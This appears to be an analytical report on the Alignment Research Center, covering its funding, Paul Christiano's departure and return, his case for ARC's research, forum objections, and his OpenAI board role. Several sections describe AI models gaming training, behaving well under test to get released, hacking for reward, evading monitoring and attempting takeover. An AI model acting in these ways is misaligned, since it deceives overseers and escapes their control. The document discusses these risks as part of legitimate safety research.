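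ARC's funders since then are much harder to identify. The public version of its 2024 filing omits donors' names, and in November 2025 Open Philanthropy still listed only its two 2022 grants to ARC. At the end of 2024, ARC's net assets included $490,179 that METR owed it. Including management costs, the theory programme was spending about $2.4 million a year, so ARC had enough to last roughly 16 months, until the spring of 2026, without new donations. ARC was advertising new posts and planning to grow quickly that August, so it has presumably raised more.

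## Who has led ARC, and why its founder left and returned

### Christiano's move to government

Paul Christiano led the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from 2021 until the spring of 2024, when he took a government job. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which it had recently set up inside NIST, its standards agency. According to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. He would also give guidance on conducting such tests and making the models safer. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), a staff profile created on 17 April, gives the same description.

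Neither page gives Christiano's reasons for leaving ARC, but the job was close to what ARC Evals had done. That team had left to become METR four months earlier, so anyone who wanted to test models could no longer do so at ARC. Christiano had also been a board member and technical adviser at METR, though METR now lists him as no longer affiliated.

Christiano stayed in government under two administrations, while the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On his website, he describes himself as a former technical lead of both and a current technical adviser to CAISI.

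### Jacob Hilton's time in charge

Jacob Hilton, one of the theory team's three permanent members in 2023, led ARC while Christiano was away. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on interpretability and on training models with human feedback. MATS's outdated mentor profile, *Jacob Hilton*, still lists him as ARC's executive director. ARC doesn't seem to have announced his appointment, and the exact date he took over is unclear.

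ARC's research doesn't appear to have suffered while Christiano was away. Neyman wrote in his 2025 progress report that ARC was making theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since his internship. That is an insider's opinion, but ARC also moved to the matching sampling principle and launched its public contest before Christiano returned.

Christiano hadn't entirely stopped working with ARC while he was away. ARC's blog credits him as a collaborator on research it published between Neyman's report and the opening of the contest in May 2026, so his return was probably less abrupt for the researchers than it looked from outside.

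### The team and board after his return

On 4 August 2026, Christiano announced in a forum post, *Returning to ARC*, that he had returned as executive director and that Hilton would stay as vice president of research. At the time, ARC's blog still listed only technical posts and the contest.

ARC now lists five full-time researchers on its team page: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Harshita Khera runs operations. Neyman and Mark Xu, the third permanent member of the 2023 theory team, are not on the list.

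The board's three members are Christiano, Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris, who co-founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. Hilton is not on the board. Christiano is also ARC's president, Kyle Scott is treasurer and Khera is secretary. Christiano therefore sits on the board that supervises him, which is common in small non-profits, but the other two members can outvote him.

Christiano planned to keep advising governments and AI developers alongside his work at ARC, including one day a week at CAISI as a special government employee, a category for temporary and part-time federal staff. He said in a post that ARC's research would be his main focus "for the next six months", although another copy of the post omits the time limit.

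### Why Christiano came back

Christiano argues that training may teach AI models to avoid getting caught, because developers reward success at tasks and penalise the bad behaviour they notice. Escaping human control could then give a capable enough model a way to cheat without a penalty. A model with ambitious long-term goals would be more worrying, because it might behave perfectly in every test so that developers would release it. Training would reward this good behaviour without changing the model's goals.

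The case for working at ARC then goes like this:

1. There is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.
2. If they do, slowing AI development will probably buy months or years. Christiano thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.
3. Researchers will spend that time dealing with one emergency after another, so they should start on a fallback now.
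4. ARC's approach is the most promising single fallback, with about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

The first step depends on the claim that existing methods tend to fail together. Researchers can adjust training in many ways to influence how a model behaves in new situations, but all these adjustments fail if capable models learn to game their training regardless of the details. Monitoring stops working once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out. Better tests for misalignment would still help reveal the problem, but developers might have no good way to fix it.

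The third step is easier to dispute. ARC is already automating its own technical work, so later AI models might do the research far faster than ARC can today. Christiano answers that AI models may still be poor at strategy and conceptual research when the crisis comes, and that people may not have time to check the models' ideas in unfamiliar areas. This seems a good reason to define the problems now so that AI models could work on them later, but a weaker reason for people to spend the next few years on calculations that the models may soon do for them.

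Christiano also doubts that waiting to see how current methods fail would teach researchers much. In 2016 he described what he expected powerful AI to look like, and he thinks the description fits 2026 well. In his view, a model that would try to take over the US government differs mainly in capability from one that tries to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward.

The fourth step depends on ARC's two bets about explanations. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep collecting on one side of the table, for example, people can eventually work out why. Mathematicians and physicists mostly share this expectation, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle".

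ARC's riskier bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of patterns by hand and have usually explained them by hand too. Developers find a neural network's behaviour through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the results, and ARC hopes that a similar search can find the explanations. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely.

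Christiano acknowledged in the comments that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He said that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small models, would be a huge milestone. One of these has 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. A commenter claimed to have worked out the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but was keeping the code private. To reach its most ambitious goals, ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that can't be answered by sampling.

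### What a 2% reduction in risk assumes

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%, which is a relative reduction of 2%.

If one ignores the smaller ways ARC might help, the calculation is

share of risk removed = increase in the chance of success × share of risk that success removes.

The first factor is how much ARC's work now raises the chance of success, compared with a world in which nobody does this work until later. Christiano gives the overall chance of success, about 10%, but no figure for this increase. Several combinations would produce his 2%:

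| Increase in the chance of success | Share of risk that success removes | Takeover risk after success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 16% |
| 5 points | 40% | 12% |
| 2.5 points | 80% | 4% |

The first row assumes no chance of success without ARC's work now, so success only has to remove a fifth of the risk. Christiano says success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that working now makes success significantly more likely, which seems closer to the second row. If the work adds less than two percentage points to the chance of success, even success that removes all the risk can't produce a 2% reduction.

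Christiano thinks an AI takeover could easily happen in cases where existing methods would have worked but developers used them badly. If half of the 20% risk comes from those cases, and ARC's methods don't help there, success could remove at most half of the total risk. ARC's work would then have to add at least four percentage points to the chance of success.

So his figures are consistent with one another, but they are personal guesses, and small changes in them affect the result a good deal. If the work adds one percentage point to the chance of success instead of five, and success removes 40% of the risk, the total risk falls from 20% to only 19.92%. One advantage of the bet is that, if the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

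### Objections in the comments

One commenter questioned whether there were any existing methods that could break down. The commenter argued that current models already do things people don't want, and that most so-called alignment work just adds training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. The commenter added that recent cybersecurity incidents had happened at roughly similar rates across companies' models, despite large differences in alignment spending, and that some developers had supervised their models so poorly that they took weeks to notice the models hacking other companies.

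Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Existing models have not reached that point. He also counts simple measures as methods, such as adjusting the training tasks and using another AI model to monitor traffic, and thinks developers could push them much harder. The two still disagreed about how likely such measures were to help, and Christiano didn't think that was worth arguing about there.

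This reply answers the question about definitions but also weakens the case for ARC. If existing methods could work with more effort, a researcher might reduce risk more by improving how companies use them. Christiano accepted that this was one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

Another commenter thought ARC was wrong to look for alignment inside the model, because alignment is a relationship between a model, the people it serves and their situation. An employee who follows an instruction literally may be helpful in one case and negligent in another, depending on what the manager wanted and what has changed since. A model's weights don't contain all the facts of this kind, so even someone with a complete explanation of its computation couldn't tell whether it had acted well.

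Christiano didn't answer this comment directly, but his replies to other people cover part of it. When asked about a chess program that sometimes chooses to play badly, he said that ARC's method would give a lower estimate of the program's chance of winning, but would never report that the program wasn't trying. The estimate would be lower because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to wins. To catch a takeover attempt, people could similarly estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. That estimate should jump when the attempt begins.

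This would be very useful, but people still have to choose the question, and a model might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. For such cases, ARC would need to refer directly to the hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. Christiano called his ideas about this "far from a complete story". The objection therefore still applies to subtle questions about what people want, but it is weaker for disasters that people would recognise if they saw them.

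Someone also asked why a model couldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano replied that a model can behave in training exactly as a well-behaved model would, so ordinary training has nothing to penalise. ARC wants to penalise the internal reasoning that would lead to bad behaviour outside training. He said ARC would test any such method against the case where a model deliberately tries to defeat it.

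He did not reply to a comment that the research could speed up AI development. The commenter reasoned that a much shorter explanation of how a model performs a difficult task would probably help developers build a more efficient model. ARC doesn't need its explanations to be that short, since the matching sampling principle allows them to grow in proportion to the network's number of parameters, and Christiano doesn't expect people to be able to read them. But the concern is reasonable, because if developers could train a model on its predicted behaviour in situations they can't test, they could use this to make it more capable as well as safer.

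The same commenter asked whether the approach would work for models that keep learning after release, and whether it required people to know which short-term behaviour leads to long-term catastrophe. Someone else asked about groups of AI agents interacting over long periods. Christiano didn't answer these questions either. The first question may matter soon, because an explanation of a model's weights could go out of date as the weights change.

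### The OpenAI Foundation board

Five weeks after Christiano announced his return to ARC, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards of directors, but the foundation, which made the appointment, gave a more precise account.

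The committee oversees safety and security across OpenAI. A commenter on the forum copy of Christiano's statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Other commenters doubted that OpenAI would respect this power, and one pointed out that most of the danger comes from training and using models inside the company, before any release.

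In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

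By 17 November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, also reported that he wanted AI companies to stop their work on algorithms "right now". If both one-year figures refer to the same event, his estimate more than doubled in ten weeks, which would mean that ARC has less time to produce useful research than his August argument suggested.

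The foundation announced that Christiano, as a government adviser, will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. This addresses the most obvious conflict, since CAISI tests models from companies like OpenAI, but it also removes him from the kind of work the government first hired him to do. The announcement includes no recusal for his work at ARC.

ARC may not need a broad one. It does theoretical research and no longer tests companies' models, and Christiano says he owns no OpenAI shares. But ARC's new automation lead will have to secure access to AI models and computing power, and OpenAI is an obvious supplier of both. If ARC asked OpenAI for free or early access, Christiano would have a duty to each side. He could also face a difficult choice if the safety committee had to decide whether OpenAI should adopt a method ARC developed. ARC could handle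 both cases by leaving the decisions to Shlegeris and Hoskin.

Some critics worry more about what Christiano will feel able to say. One commenter argued that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to act with less integrity. The commenter gave up their membership of Constellation, where ARC has its office, because of the appointment. Others asked about the agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. He confirmed that it was the company's standard exit agreement, that it included a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and that he hadn't discussed this publicly before. One person who had raised the issue found his explanation reasonable.

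His silence about that agreement supports the critics. But his call in November for AI companies to stop their work on algorithms was hardly cautious for someone on OpenAI's board. A harder test would be a specific OpenAI decision that he thought was dangerous, especially if ARC had come to depend on the company for models or computing power.
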